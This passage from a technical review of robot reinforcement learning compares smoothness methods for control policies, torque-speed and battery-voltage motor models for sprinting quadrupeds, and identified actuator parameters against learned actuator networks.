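Neuroflight's reward already penalized large changes in the motor commands, but in the CAPS tests its policy still had an Sm of 0.00323 in simulation, eleven times the PID controller's, and 0.0043 in flight. By this measure, most of the jitter was there before the move to hardware. *How to Train your Quadrotor* instead says the reward produced smooth control in simulation and attributes the oscillation to that move.

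The jitter also doesn't seem to have improved the tracking. The policies from *How to Train your Quadrotor* had almost no oscillation, and their average error in simulation was 6.75 deg/s, against 7.30 for Neuroflight. Since much smoother commands can do the task at least as well, the jitter probably remained because training failed to remove it, not because it earned reward that only an unphysical motor could provide.

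Mysore and colleagues blame the way Neuroflight combined its rewards. It added five terms with very different sizes: the smoothness penalty had a coefficient of 100, while penalties for commands outside the motors' range had a coefficient of a billion. In a sum, a policy can also make up for poor smoothness by doing well on something else. They replaced the sum with a geometric mean, which in simplified form is

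r = (r_tracking · r_thrust · r_smoothness)^(1/3)

Each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1, so a very low score on any part pulls down the whole reward. The policy also received its previous command and trained on continuously changing pilot inputs. All the resulting policies flew, and their strongest high-frequency oscillation was at about 130 Hz, with a much smaller amplitude than Neuroflight's.

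These policies tracked the pilot better than the CAPS policies and drew only slightly more current, a difference well within the variation between policies. A carefully designed reward can therefore produce smooth control too. The two sets of policies also differed in their observations and training inputs, so we can't tell from these results which kind of penalty is better in general.

Longer training improved scores in simulation but often worsened them on the drone, and preliminary tests suggested that the motor commands became noisier. The team therefore stopped training after about a million steps.

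### The cost in responsiveness

A policy that reacts weakly to noise also reacts weakly to real errors. Engineers can express the limit on its reactions with a Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L for which

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

holds for every pair of states. If L is 2, a change of 0.1 in the state can change the command by at most 0.2.

Such a limit can keep the example joint from the Minitaur section stable. The joint's PD controller has a stiffness of 50 Nm/rad. If the policy also moves the target angle by L radians against every radian of deviation, the total stiffness becomes 50 · (1 + L) Nm/rad. With a 17 ms delay on all the feedback and the best possible damping, the joint stays stable up to about 190 Nm/rad, so L can be at most about 2.8. A limit far below 2.8 would weaken the joint's response more than stability requires.

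On the drone, CAPS had almost twice the tracking error of Neuroflight. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 deg/s acceptable for flight. The spatial-only version had almost three times Neuroflight's error, so requiring similar commands in similar states seems to have been the part of CAPS that worsened tracking more.

Smoothing can also weaken a sudden change in command that a task needs. *L2C2* (2022) found that CAPS made policies too smooth and hurt their performance, for instance when a pendulum had to switch from swinging up to balancing. The L2C2 method compares the command in the current state with the command in a randomly chosen state. The distance between the two states depends on how far the robot moves in one step, so the method accounts for the speed of the motion. It also smooths the algorithm's estimates of future reward as well as the policy.

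A low-pass filter can be added to the commands without retraining, but it introduces a lag that was absent from the policy's training. In the CAPS team's tests on the one-number task, some filters caused slight overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control. The team also tried to train drone policies with the filter and a history of past states, without success. Filters work on some robots, including Jueying, which was trained with one. Christmann and colleagues call them effective and common in practice, but note that a policy whose commands are filtered may produce even larger oscillations in the raw commands.

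### Lipschitz-constrained policies

Humanoid researchers have taken up a related method that penalizes the slope of the policy directly. *DAMP* (2026) gives the penalty for these Lipschitz-constrained policies as

L_GP = E[ ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖² ]

where π(a|s) is the probability density of choosing action a in state s, and ∇_s is its rate of change as the state changes. For a Gaussian policy with one command, mean μ(s) and a fixed spread σ, the average over actions works out as

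L_GP = E[ ‖∇_s μ(s)‖² ] / σ²

The penalty is therefore the squared slope of the policy's average command, divided by the variance of its random exploration. The algorithm can calculate the slope of a neural network exactly, so the penalty needs no artificial noise. If training can adjust σ, the policy can also lower the penalty by behaving more randomly.

Despite the name, this is a penalty and doesn't guarantee any particular L. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses a stricter method, dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. No normalized layer can then enlarge a difference, so the whole network can't either, provided its activation functions don't. The limit applies in every state, including those where a robot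 needs to react sharply.

### The 2024 benchmark

Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods on eight simulated tasks, with nine training runs for each combination. The best overall was a hybrid of L2C2 and LipsNet, a network design that learns how sharply its output may change with its input in each state. They report that the hybrid made commands 26.8% smoother on average and lowered the task reward by at most 2.8%.

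Those figures leave out two tasks on which results varied widely between methods. In one, landing a simulated spacecraft, the hybrid's average reward fell from 170 to −281. The team suspects that the controller settled on smooth commands before it had learned to land. Normalizing only the network's last layer also produced very smooth commands for a simulated hand that had to turn a cube, but its reward fell from 5,025 to 166. Smoothness scores mean little without task scores, because a robot that does nothing also scores as perfectly smooth.

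The team also ran every method on a real quadruped in three tasks: imitating a recorded gait, following a velocity command and standing on its hind legs. Compared with ordinary training, all the methods made the commands smoother in the velocity task, but several made them less smooth in the other two. The benefits were often smaller than in simulation, partly because every policy in this comparison had trained with domain randomization, which already smooths the commands. L2C2 and its hybrid with LipsNet did best on the robot. Each measurement covered only six seconds of movement, which is too short to assess wear.

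Some of the clearest differences appeared when people lifted the robot or turned it over. The ordinary policies tended to send bursts of high-frequency commands, while the hybrid policy stopped moving until the robot was upright on the ground again. Average smoothness during normal walking would not reveal this risk, because the bursts occur only in states that were rare in training.

### Humanoids that dance, walk and carry

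A humanoid can also complete its task while its motors shake. *AGILE* (2026) reports two policies that performed the same dance on real hardware. The one trained without L2C2, a method that limits the response to small changes in the input, made the actuators oscillate audibly at a high frequency. In simulation, L2C2 reduced joint acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), joint-limit violations and the share of motion energy above 10 Hz. The benefit grew as sensor noise increased, as one would expect from such a method.

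*Athena-WBC* (2026) compared ways of smoothing a humanoid's imitation of recorded movements. Without smoothing, a policy's commands had more high-frequency energy than a reference policy's on 4,309 of 4,319 recordings. CAPS reduced the jitter and gave the lowest tracking errors, but its commands had less high-frequency energy than the reference's on only 584 recordings. Its successor, Grad-CAPS, suppressed the jitter more consistently but tracked less accurately. Smoothness penalties in the reward also made the tracking more cautious.

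A humanoid's arms and legs need different amounts of smoothing, because the legs have to react quickly to uneven ground. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, therefore set separate limits for the two halves of a Unitree G1. For example, they limited joint acceleration to 20 rad/s² in the arms and 600 rad/s² in the legs and waist. Their method has no smoothness reward. Training instead maximizes

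E[ Σ γ^t · r_t · Π (1 − δ_k) ]

where the product runs over all steps k before t. The number δ_k is the probability that the episode ends at step k, which would cost the policy all later rewards. It is zero until a joint reaches 70% of one of its limits, then rises. A designer can choose the limits in physical units from measurements of the robot, whereas the weight of a reward penalty has no direct physical meaning.

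In simulation, they compared this method with Lipschitz-constrained policies and with a reward that penalized both changes in the command and changes in those changes. The average rate of change in the commands was 5.02 with the new method, 5.92 with the reward penalties and 8.75 with the Lipschitz method. The reward penalties gave smoother leg movements than the Lipschitz method, but the Lipschitz method followed the commanded speed slightly better, so the two may just balance smoothness and responsiveness differently. Making the new method's penalty rise more steeply nearly eliminated violations of the limits but increased the velocity error from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s.

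Tests on the real G1 compared the new method with the reward penalties but left out the Lipschitz policies. The new method reduced the average rate of change in the arm commands from 0.25 to 0.10 and joint acceleration in the arms by more than half. When the robot carried a 1.2 kg weight in one hand, it completed every run without help under the new method, while an operator had to step in with the other policies.

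The legs changed much less. The rate of change in their commands fell only from 1.04 to 1.03, although a measure of their mechanical energy dropped by 27%. These figures are averages over three runs and don't include motor temperatures. The energy measure multiplies torque by joint speed, so it leaves out the heat from a motor that pushes back and forth without moving the joint.

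## Sprinting quadrupeds: torque that the motor cannot deliver at speed

Even a policy that issues smooth commands can depend on a motor that nobody can build. An electric motor produces less torque the faster it turns, but many simulated motors can deliver full torque at any speed. The difference hardly matters for a slow walk, but a sprinting robot needs large torques from joints that are already turning fast. Three research groups added this limit to their simulators and trained quadrupeds that reached top speeds between 5 and 13 m/s.

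### Why torque falls with speed

Back-EMF, the opposing voltage in Minitaur's motor equations, leaves less voltage to drive current as a motor speeds up. At standstill the full battery voltage is available, and the motor can produce its stall torque, τ_stall. At the no-load speed, ω₀, the back-EMF equals the battery voltage and no current flows. Between these points, the largest torque in the direction of motion falls along a straight line:

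τ_max(ω) = τ_stall · (1 − ω/ω₀)

Suppose a joint has a stall torque of 40 Nm and a no-load speed of 20 rad/s. The table compares it with a simulated joint whose only limit is a fixed maximum torque of 40 Nm. Mechanical power is torque times speed.

| Joint speed | Real joint | Simulated joint with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 30 Nm, 150 W | 40 Nm, 200 W |
| 10 rad/s | 20 Nm, 200 W | 40 Nm, 400 W |
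| 15 rad/s | 10 Nm, 150 W | 40 Nm, 600 W |

The real joint's power peaks at 200 W, at half its no-load speed. At 15 rad/s the simulated joint delivers three times that.

The extra power makes the simulated legs swing faster. With the 0.1 kg·m² of inertia from the earlier delay example, the simulated joint accelerates from rest to 15 rad/s in 37.5 ms, while the real joint needs about 69 ms. KAIST Hound, one of the three sprinting robots, completes a full stride in 250 ms at top speed, so a 32 ms difference per swing would matter a lot.

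Simulators often take a single maximum torque and a single maximum speed for each joint from a robot description file. These limits form a rectangle on a graph of torque against speed. *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives limits of 33.5 Nm and 21 rad/s for the joints of a quadruped built from a Unitree A1. A simulator that applied the two limits separately would let a joint reach both at once and deliver about 700 W.

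A real motor's torque-speed envelope is closer to a trapezoid. The maximum torque is flat at low speed, because engineers cap the current to protect the windings, and falls at higher speed as the back-EMF grows. The envelope is wider for braking, because the back-EMF helps drive the current when the torque opposes the motion. At 15 rad/s, the voltage would allow the example joint 70 Nm of braking torque, so the current limit takes effect first. A fixed torque limit is therefore roughly right for braking but too high when the motor accelerates a joint at high speed.

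### KAIST Hound: clipping the torque during training

KAIST Hound is a 45 kg electric quadruped from a South Korean university. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained its policy with torques clipped to what the motors could deliver. They wrote the voltage limit as

−V_bus ≤ (R/K_t) · τ + ω/K_v ≤ V_bus

where V_bus is the supply voltage, R the winding resistance, K_t the torque per ampere and K_v the speed per volt. The first term in the middle is the voltage that pushes current through the windings, and the second is the back-EMF. A separate cap marks the torque at which the motor produces 20% less than a straight-line relation to current would predict. The engineers could take these limits from the motor's data sheet.

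After the PD controller computes the joint torques, the simulator converts each joint's torque and speed to the values at the motor, clips the torque, and converts it back. On Hound, the knee motor's speed depends partly on how fast the hip turns, so the simulator has to treat hip and knee together instead of limiting each joint separately.

Shin and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on the real robot. They raised the speed of a treadmill in steps of 0.5 m/s and counted a speed as reached if Hound kept up for 10 seconds. The policy trained with the limit reached 6.5 m/s, and a policy trained without it reached 4.5 m/s. Two other changes mattered less. Hound still reached 5.5 m/s with its original, heavier feet and 6.0 m/s without a reward for a symmetrical gait.

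Below 3 m/s, the policy trained without the motor's speed-dependent torque limit stayed within it, and adding the limit afterwards did not reduce its reward in simulation. From 4 m/s upward, adding the limit did reduce its reward. On the treadmill, the gap between this policy's simulated and real rewards kept widening with speed until the robot fell at 5 m/s. For the policy trained with the limit, the gap stopped growing at about 3.5 m/s.

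This is good evidence that the missing limit hurts a real robot, but it suggests a mismatch between simulation and hardware more than exploitation of the simulator. Both policies reached 6.5 m/s in simulation. The unlimited policy used torque that no real Hound motor could supply, but a gait within the motor's envelope was just as fast, so the impossible torque did not raise top speed. Training commands stopped at 7 m/s, so it might have helped at higher speeds. It may also have earned reward in some other way, since top speed is only one part of the score.

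Clipping also changed the policy's commands. In each round of training, the team counted how many of 160,000 torque commands lay outside the envelope. The share rose as the commanded speed increased, but it settled at a much lower level with clipping. Shin and colleagues attribute the lower share to the penalty for sudden changes in the target angle. With clipping, a command beyond the envelope produces no more torque than one at its edge, but the larger change in target angle incurs a larger penalty. A policy trained without this penalty made the real robot vibrate.

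Outdoors, on a polyurethane running track, Hound reached 5.9 m/s and ran 100 m in 19.87 seconds. It completed all nine attempts without falling.

### Spot: fitting the envelope to recorded runs

Engineers who lack a usable data sheet can estimate the envelope from the robot's movements. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for Spot, Boston Dynamics' commercial quadruped, in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*. The company's *Spot Specifications* gives a maximum speed of 1.6 m/s with the standard controller.

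Spot's motor controllers measure and correct the torque they produce, which makes its actuators easier to model than many others. The team gave the hips a fixed torque limit and delayed all commands by 5 ms to match the measured communication delay. The knees were harder to model because a screw mechanism drives them and their available torque depends on both angle and speed. The manufacturer's documentation gave the limit for each angle, but the team had to estimate the limit for each speed and the friction in the joints.

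They first trained a policy with default values and recorded how Spot moved under it. The robot ran four sequences of commands, five times each, including a run at 4 m/s and a series of random changes in direction. The team then searched for simulator settings that made the simulated robot move the same way.

Miller and colleagues compared how often each joint angle, joint velocity and policy command occurred in the simulated and real robots, ignoring the order of events. Comparing the two robots moment by moment doesn't work well over a whole run, because small errors accumulate until the simulated robot is at a different point in its stride. Restarting the simulator at each recorded moment would avoid this drift, but it requires quantities that Spot's sensors can't measure directly, such as the height of the body. They used two measures to compare the distributions. The Wasserstein distance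 is the smallest average distance the simulated data points would have to move to reproduce the real distribution. Maximum Mean Discrepancy compares the averages of the two data sets after a transformation that makes the averages also reflect differences in the distributions' shape.

The search algorithm CMA-ES then adjusted two numbers for friction and six for the torque-speed envelope. It draws candidate settings from a bell curve, shifts the curve toward the candidates that match best, and repeats. The team ran 100 rounds with ten candidates each.

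In the fitted model, the knee can produce 97 Nm in one direction at speeds up to 9.48 rad/s. Above that, the torque falls, reaching zero at 25.03 rad/s. If it falls in a straight line, about 63 Nm remain at 15 rad/s. The search started from a much weaker knee, with 70 Nm at standstill and only 17.5 Nm at 15 rad/s. Fitting to data can therefore loosen a limit as well as tighten it. A limit that is too tight would also slow the robot, because the policy would never learn to use all the torque the motor has.

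After Spot was retrained with the fitted values, its top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. It could also run with a gait in which all four feet leave the ground at once, which had previously failed on the hardware. The fitted friction and small adjustments to the reward may have contributed, so Spot's gain is weaker evidence of the envelope's effect than Hound's treadmill test.

### When the battery voltage drops

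The envelope depends on the supply voltage, and a battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a large current. If V is the present voltage and V_nom the nominal one, the formula for the available torque becomes

τ_max(ω) = τ_stall · (V/V_nom − ω/ω₀)

A small voltage drop matters a lot at high speed. If the voltage falls by 10%, the example joint loses 10% of its torque at standstill but 40% at 15 rad/s, where torque falls from 10 to 6 Nm.

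*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* describes the Spot study as modeling the battery voltage. Miller and colleagues contradict this, reporting that they left out the limits on power distribution and blaming that omission for slow leg swings that remained after the fit. Shin and colleagues charged Hound's battery to 81 V instead of its maximum of 84 V to leave room for the current that flows back when the legs brake.

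The most detailed battery model among these projects comes from a humanoid on monkey bars. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a robot to jump up to a bar, swing from bar to bar and drop down again. Their simulator adds up the size of the torque in every joint, S, and moves the battery voltage toward a target:

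V_target = V_nom − k_sag · S

The nominal voltage is 51 V, and k_sag is 0.0375 V per Nm. If the joints together exert 400 Nm, the voltage falls toward 36 V, completing 63% of the drop in 0.1 seconds. The simulator then scales every motor's stall torque and no-load speed by V/V_nom. All the joints share one battery, so a hard push with the legs also weakens the arms, an effect that separate limits for each joint can't reproduce.

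On the real robot, mechanical power peaked at 2.11 kW during the jump, and the voltage fell to 34.7 V, 68% of nominal. The same drop would cut the example joint's torque at 10 rad/s from 20 to 7 Nm and leave the joint unable to push at 15 rad/s.

Without the battery model in training, the jump drew so much current that the voltage fell too low to keep the robot running, which is called a brownout. The team added the model to training, together with a reward penalty for voltages below 40 V, and saw no brownouts in any hardware trial. The robot still made the jump in all 15 trials and completed the whole sequence in 14. The battery could therefore power the jump, which again suggests mismatch.

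The model simplifies the battery by treating a joint that holds still under load the same as one that moves fast with the same torque, although the moving joint draws more power. Ongan and colleagues tuned the simulated voltage to match recordings of jumps, so the model may be less accurate for other movements.

A policy can also respond to the voltage directly. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) gives a drone's policy a smoothed voltage reading as an extra input. The baseline policies also train with a simulated battery, so the comparison isolates the effect of observing the voltage.

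### BlackPanther2: two more losses at high speed

In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues describe BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped with a 60 V supply and springs in its joints. Their simulator limits torque more tightly than Hound's because it includes a voltage loss that the straight-line envelope leaves out.

The loss comes from the way three-phase motors work. Their controllers describe voltage and current along two axes that turn with the rotor. The d-axis points along the rotor's magnetic field, and current along the other axis, the q-axis, produces the torque. BlackPanther2's controllers hold the d-axis current at zero, so a simple model assumes that the d-axis needs no voltage either. At a steady speed, however, the two voltages are

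v_q = R_s · i_q + N · ω · ψ_m

v_d = −N · ω · L_q · i_q

Here i_q is the current that produces the torque, R_s the winding resistance, N the number of pairs of magnetic poles, ω the motor speed, ψ_m the strength of the rotor's magnetic field and L_q the inductance of the windings. The q-axis voltage consists of the same resistance and back-EMF terms as in Hound's model, which has no d-axis term. The controller needs d-axis voltage to keep the d-axis current at zero as the motor turns, because the torque-producing current creates a magnetic field. That voltage grows with both speed and torque, so it matters most in a sprint.

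The two axes are at right angles, so their voltages combine as the sides of a right triangle:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (γ · V_bus / √3)²

The factor γ is a safety margin of 0.95. For BlackPanther2's 60 V supply, the right-hand side is the square of 32.9 V, which is the limit on the combined voltage. Suppose a movement needs 30 V on the q-axis and 15 V on the d-axis. A model that ignores the d-axis would allow it, because 30 V is below the limit. The combined voltage of 33.5 V is above it, so the real motor can't make the movement.

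Tao and colleagues also modeled magnetic saturation, in which the motor's iron core approaches its magnetic limit and torque flattens at high current, as it did on Minitaur. If τ_c is the commanded torque and τ_m the maximum torque, the delivered torque is

τ_output = τ_c · (1 − α · |τ_c| / τ_m)

where α is a constant fitted to measurements. If α were 0.2, the motor would deliver 90% of a command for half the maximum torque, and 80% of a command for the maximum. Hound's team had handled the same effect on the robot itself, by sending extra current to make up for the lost torque.

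Both BlackPanther2 equations describe steady operation. They limit the simulated motor's torque but add no delay. The motor can still reverse its torque instantly within those limits, and the training reward separately penalizes abrupt changes in the commands.

BlackPanther2 reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. Side tethers limited its drift while it accelerated, but they were slack at top speed and never pulled it forward. The robot reached 11.65 m/s outdoors on concrete and ran 100 m in 11.67 seconds. Tao and colleagues believe this is a world record for quadruped robots. Their plots of torque against speed show the hind hip motors working close to their limits, in good agreement with the simulation.

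### What each part of the method contributed

To find out how much the motor model mattered, Tao and colleagues trained several policies and compared their top speeds. They also varied how training set the target speed. In their own method, each new target was within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed. The alternatives drew targets at random from the full range, up to 12 m/s, or changed them at a fixed acceleration.

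The stability score is the sum of the body's squared pitch and roll rates over a run, divided by the full method's result. Lower scores mean a steadier body.

| Motor limits in training | Target speeds in training | Top speed | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined model (full method) | Near the current speed | 12.4 m/s | 1.000 |
| Simplified DC model, without the d-axis voltage | Near the current speed | 11.7 m/s | 1.070 |
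| Fixed torque limit | Near the current speed | 11.0 m/s | 1.212 |
| Refined model | Random | 11.0 m/s | 1.452 |
| Fixed torque limit (baseline) | Random | 9.4 m/s | 0.876 |
| Refined model | Fixed acceleration | Training collapsed | None |

The full method was 3.0 m/s (32%) faster than the baseline, which used a different motor model and chose its targets differently. The other rows separate these two effects. Replacing the fixed torque limit with the refined motor model added 1.6 m/s when the targets were random and 1.4 m/s when they stayed near the current speed. Changing the targets had effects of the same size, so the motor model accounts for about half of the improvement. Of the motor model's share, 0.7 m/s came from the ordinary straight-line envelope and 0.7 m/s from the refinements.

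The baseline had the steadiest body but also the lowest top speed. Since it never ran at 11 or 12 m/s, its stability score isn't directly comparable with the others. Tao and colleagues say it tended to pitch forward during hard acceleration, which limited its speed. Among the policies with targets near the current speed, stability improved with each step toward a more accurate motor model.

All of these numbers come from simulation. The team trained the policies in one simulator, IsaacGym, and compared them in another, MuJoCo, with what they call realistic dynamic constraints. Changing simulators catches policies that depend on the quirks of one physics engine. But if the MuJoCo robot used the refined motor model, as it presumably did, the policy trained with that model had the advantage of being tested on the same motor model. The top speeds are also single figures, with no spread reported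 across training runs, so the 0.7 m/s credited to the refinements is uncertain.

The simulated speeds don't predict the real ones exactly either. On the treadmill, the robot ran 0.8 m/s faster than the full method's best simulated speed, and outdoors it ran 0.75 m/s slower. These errors are about as large as the speed difference between the refined and simplified motor models, so only hardware runs with both models could show whether the refinements made the real robot faster.

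### Did the policies exploit the impossible torque?

Tao and colleagues argue that the slower policies learned to exploit torque that real motors cannot produce, because the simulator they were trained in had no torque-speed limit. On the real robot, they argue, the motors cut this torque off, which leaves the robot short of power and makes its body pitch back and forth.

The argument is plausible. At high speed, a fixed torque limit lets a simulated joint deliver several times the power of the real one, and the reward barely discouraged a policy from using it. The penalty for joint power has a coefficient of one millionth, so even if all 12 joints delivered 600 W at once, the penalty would be 0.0072, compared with a reward of up to 1 for matching the target speed. The team's plots also show that both their own policy and one trained without the envelope push their simulated motors to the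 limits they were given.

But the 1.4 m/s difference between the policies trained with a fixed limit and with the refined model is the speed lost by training with the wrong motor model. Mismatch alone could cause that loss, so the ablation doesn't measure what the policy gained.

The retraining test from the first section also requires the fixed-limit policy's top speed in its own training simulator, which is missing. A speed well above 12.4 m/s would suggest exploitation, and one close to it, mismatch. Hound's results are consistent with mismatch up to 6.5 m/s. BlackPanther2 runs nearly twice as fast, and the real and simulated envelopes differ more at that speed, so exploitation is more likely there, though still unproven.

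### Comparing the three robots

Tao and colleagues also compare BlackPanther2 with other robots and take its small gap between simulated and outdoor speed as a sign that precise motor limits are valuable. But the robots differ in many ways besides their motor models.

| | KAIST Hound | Spot | BlackPanther2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 45 kg | 33.8 kg | 36.5 kg |
| Supply voltage | 81 V when charged | up to 58.8 V | 60 V |
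| Source of the envelope | Motor data sheet | Fitted to recorded runs | Motor equations, with saturation fitted to measurements |
| Treadmill speed | 6.5 m/s | not given | 13.2 m/s |
| Outdoor speed | 5.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 11.65 m/s |

BlackPanther2 ran outdoors at 94% of its simulated top speed. Hound, which used the simpler straight-line envelope, reached 91% of its own. The ground could explain a difference this small. BlackPanther2 ran on concrete, while Hound ran on a soft track, which Shin and colleagues think slowed it down. The teams also measured speed differently, Hound's with a neural network that estimates it from the robot's sensors and BlackPanther2's with high-precision satellite positioning.

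BlackPanther2's baseline policy is better evidence of how much of the speed difference between the two robots the motor model can explain. It was trained with a fixed torque limit and random targets and still reached 9.4 m/s in simulation, well above the 6.5 m/s that Hound reached with a correct envelope. Most of the difference must therefore come from other things, such as the robots' legs, gears, springs and motors.

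## Identified motor parameters compared with learned networks

ANYmal's developers replaced the simulated motor with a learned network, and the builders of the sprinting quadrupeds wrote the motor's torque limits as equations. Anyone training a policy today must make a similar choice, because the usual starting point is still close to an ideal actuator. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) describe this starting point as a nearly perfect torque source controlled by a PD law.

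### What a simulated joint leaves out

Researchers mostly choose among four kinds of motor model, and each keeps some of the idealization unless the user removes it:

- An ideal PD actuator applies its torque at once, often with no limit except a fixed maximum.
- A DC-motor model adds the torque-speed envelope. Inside the envelope, the torque can still reverse instantly.
- A delayed PD actuator responds to commands that are a few milliseconds old, but it can still deliver full torque at any speed.
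- An actuator network contains only the effects that appeared in its training data.

Users can combine existing motor models or write their own. Chuang and colleagues, for example, modeled the servos of their robot hand as voltage-driven DC motors with detailed friction. They fitted the model to one servo swinging a pendulum on a test bench, then used the same values for all 16 joints. Their simulation ran in mjlab, a framework built on a version of the physics engine MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors.

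A delay or a torque-speed envelope changes only the torque. The rotor's inertia and the gearbox's friction and damping are separate settings of the simulated joint. Kovalev and colleagues point out that many robot models leave these settings at the simulator's defaults, which are zero in MuJoCo.

The team trained two policies for a small walking robot called miniPi, both without domain randomization, to measure the effect of the default joint settings. One policy used the defaults, and the other used values for armature, friction and damping that the team had identified from recorded motion. In ten runs of seven seconds each, the default policy covered an average of 1.12 m and turned 109 degrees away from its heading, while the other covered 1.64 m and turned 27 degrees. At the highest speed used in training, 0.4 m/s, the robot would have covered 2.8 m, so the better joint model made up only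 part of the shortfall. The comparison rests on one policy per model, so luck in training may account for some of the difference.

### Forty-nine numbers for a quadruped

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, returned to this problem in the laboratory that had introduced ANYmal's actuator network. Instead of a network, they used a short equation for each joint:

I · q̈ + d · q̇ = kp · (q* − q + b) − kd · q̇ − f · sign(q̇)

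Here q* is the target angle that the computer sent T seconds earlier. Each joint has four unknowns: the armature I, the damping d of the motor and gearbox, a friction f of constant size that always opposes the motion, and the offset b, a small error in the joint's measured zero position. All joints share the delay T, so a quadruped with 12 joints has 49 unknowns, whereas the 2019 network had 2,369. The masses and lengths of the legs come from the robot's design files.

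The gains kp and kd have to be known in advance. Multiplying every coefficient in the equation by the same factor doesn't change the joint's motion, so a recording of that motion can't determine them all.

To collect data, the team fixed each robot's trunk in the air and swung all the leg joints at once, gradually raising the frequency. About 20 seconds of joint-angle data was enough. Ground contact would have added forces that the robot can't measure. It would also have made the drives' effect on the motion hard to detect, because the trunk would then add ten to a hundred times as much inertia at a joint as the leg and drive do.

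The simulator then replayed the recorded commands on 4,096 copies of the robot, each with different values for the unknowns. CMA-ES, which Spot's team also used, searched for the values that made the simulated joint angles match the recorded ones most closely. A search took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

Ideally, the recorded motion should include frequencies up to half the policy rate, or 25 Hz for a 50 Hz policy, because a policy can't command anything faster. ANYmal's structure allowed only 2 Hz when the robot was hanging in the air. In a 2 Hz swing, ANYmal's fitted damping of about 5 Nm·s/rad produces more than four times as much torque as an armature of 0.09 kg·m², the value fitted for one front hip. The recording therefore determines the damping much better than the rotor's inertia.

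### Tests from one motor to thirteen robots

Bjelonic and colleagues first tested a single hip motor from TYTAN, a 52 kg quadruped built at ETH Zurich. They bolted it to a frame and sent it current commands at rising frequencies. Up to 25 Hz, the motor's torque matched the command in size and lagged it by no more than 5 degrees, so an ideal torque source is a good model of this motor itself. The important errors come from the delay before the command arrives and from the inertia, friction and damping between the motor and the leg.

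They then attached a weight to the motor at known distances and checked whether the method could recover the inertia. The fitted value was within 2% of the calculated one for the bare motor, 6% with a mounting bracket and 15% with the weight. The drive's firmware contains feed-forward terms that compensate for friction and uneven motor torque. Switching these on raised the fitted inertia by about half the rotor's own value, although nothing mechanical had changed, so parameters identified in one firmware mode are wrong for another.

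The armature fitted for a TYTAN hip on the whole robot was about four times what the bench test predicted. The team removed the lower leg, let the thigh swing like a pendulum and found that its inertia was more than three times the value in the design files. The search could not adjust the thigh's inertia, so it had raised the armature instead.

The two corrections have the same effect while the trunk is fixed, but differ once it moves. Armature resists only rotation at the joint, while a heavy thigh also resists being carried along by the trunk. A fitted parameter with a physical name may therefore be compensating for an error elsewhere in the model.

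The fitted model of TYTAN still matched the real joints after the team more than doubled the gains. On MINIMAL, a 4 kg quadruped made largely of 3D-printed parts, the model also reproduced sudden random steps, a kind of motion absent from the fitting data.

The team compared the identified parameters directly with a learned network on ANYmal, using the current network from ANYbotics, the robot's maker, rather than the one from 2019. With the robot in the air, one simulated hip was about 5 degrees away from the real one when the simulation used the network, and the identified parameters gave smaller errors in both angle and velocity. A misaligned sensor can't explain most of that 5-degree error, because the offset fitted for that joint was only 1.3 degrees.

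The advantage disappeared on the ground, where policies trained with either model walked forward at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. A policy trained without an actuator model lost control in about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. That policy could still turn the robot on the spot.

In the 2019 experiment, a hand-tuned analytical model failed as completely as the ideal motor. The 2025 equation is simpler than that model, with no term for ANYmal's springs and a single delay of 7.5 ms, yet it matched a network at walking speed. The automatic search over whole-robot motion seems to have mattered more than the equation's physical detail, although the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different generations of the robot.

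The team reports detailed measurements only for its three main quadrupeds, but lists ten other robots that use the method, including Sony's robot dog Aibo, the humanoids NAO and GR-1, and two robot hands. It trained the policies for the main three without randomizing the robots' dynamics, though it still varied the terrain and ground friction and pushed the robots at random.

Bjelonic and colleagues credit the lack of randomization with letting ANYmal walk with straighter knees, which saves energy. The robot walked 4.12 km on one charge, compared with 2.64 km in an earlier study that used an actuator network. However, the earlier study used an older ANYmal, and the new policy was trained with a reward based on energy losses, so the extra distance doesn't measure the benefit of the motor model alone.

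### How gearbox damping makes delay less dangerous

The damping values help explain why the ANYmal policy trained with an ideal motor model shook violently in 2019. The newer ANYmal's drives have a fitted damping of 4.3 to 5.4 Nm·s/rad, about eight times the damping in the robot's PD controller.

This matters because gearbox damping acts immediately, while the damping from a controller arrives late. With gearbox damping included, the loop gain of the example joint from the Minitaur section becomes

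√(kp² + kd² · ω²) / (ω · √(I² · ω² + d²))

With an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², ANYmal's present gains of 85 Nm/rad and 0.6 Nm·s/rad, and no gearbox damping, the joint stays stable for feedback delays of up to 7 ms. With gearbox damping of d = 5 Nm·s/rad, it stays stable for delays of up to about 84 ms.

This fits the earlier suggestion that the 2019 policy had learned to supply damping the real gearbox already provided, which would be a mismatch rather than exploitation. The older robot's damping may have been different, though.

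The velocity readings that the PD controller uses for damping can also lag. Bjelonic and colleagues note that drives often smooth these readings with a low-pass filter, sometimes with a cut-off as low as 25 Hz. A first-order filter with that cut-off would add a lag of about 6 ms. Bjelonic and colleagues recommend including the filter in the simulator if its effect is noticeable.

### Friction on a robot with waterproof joints

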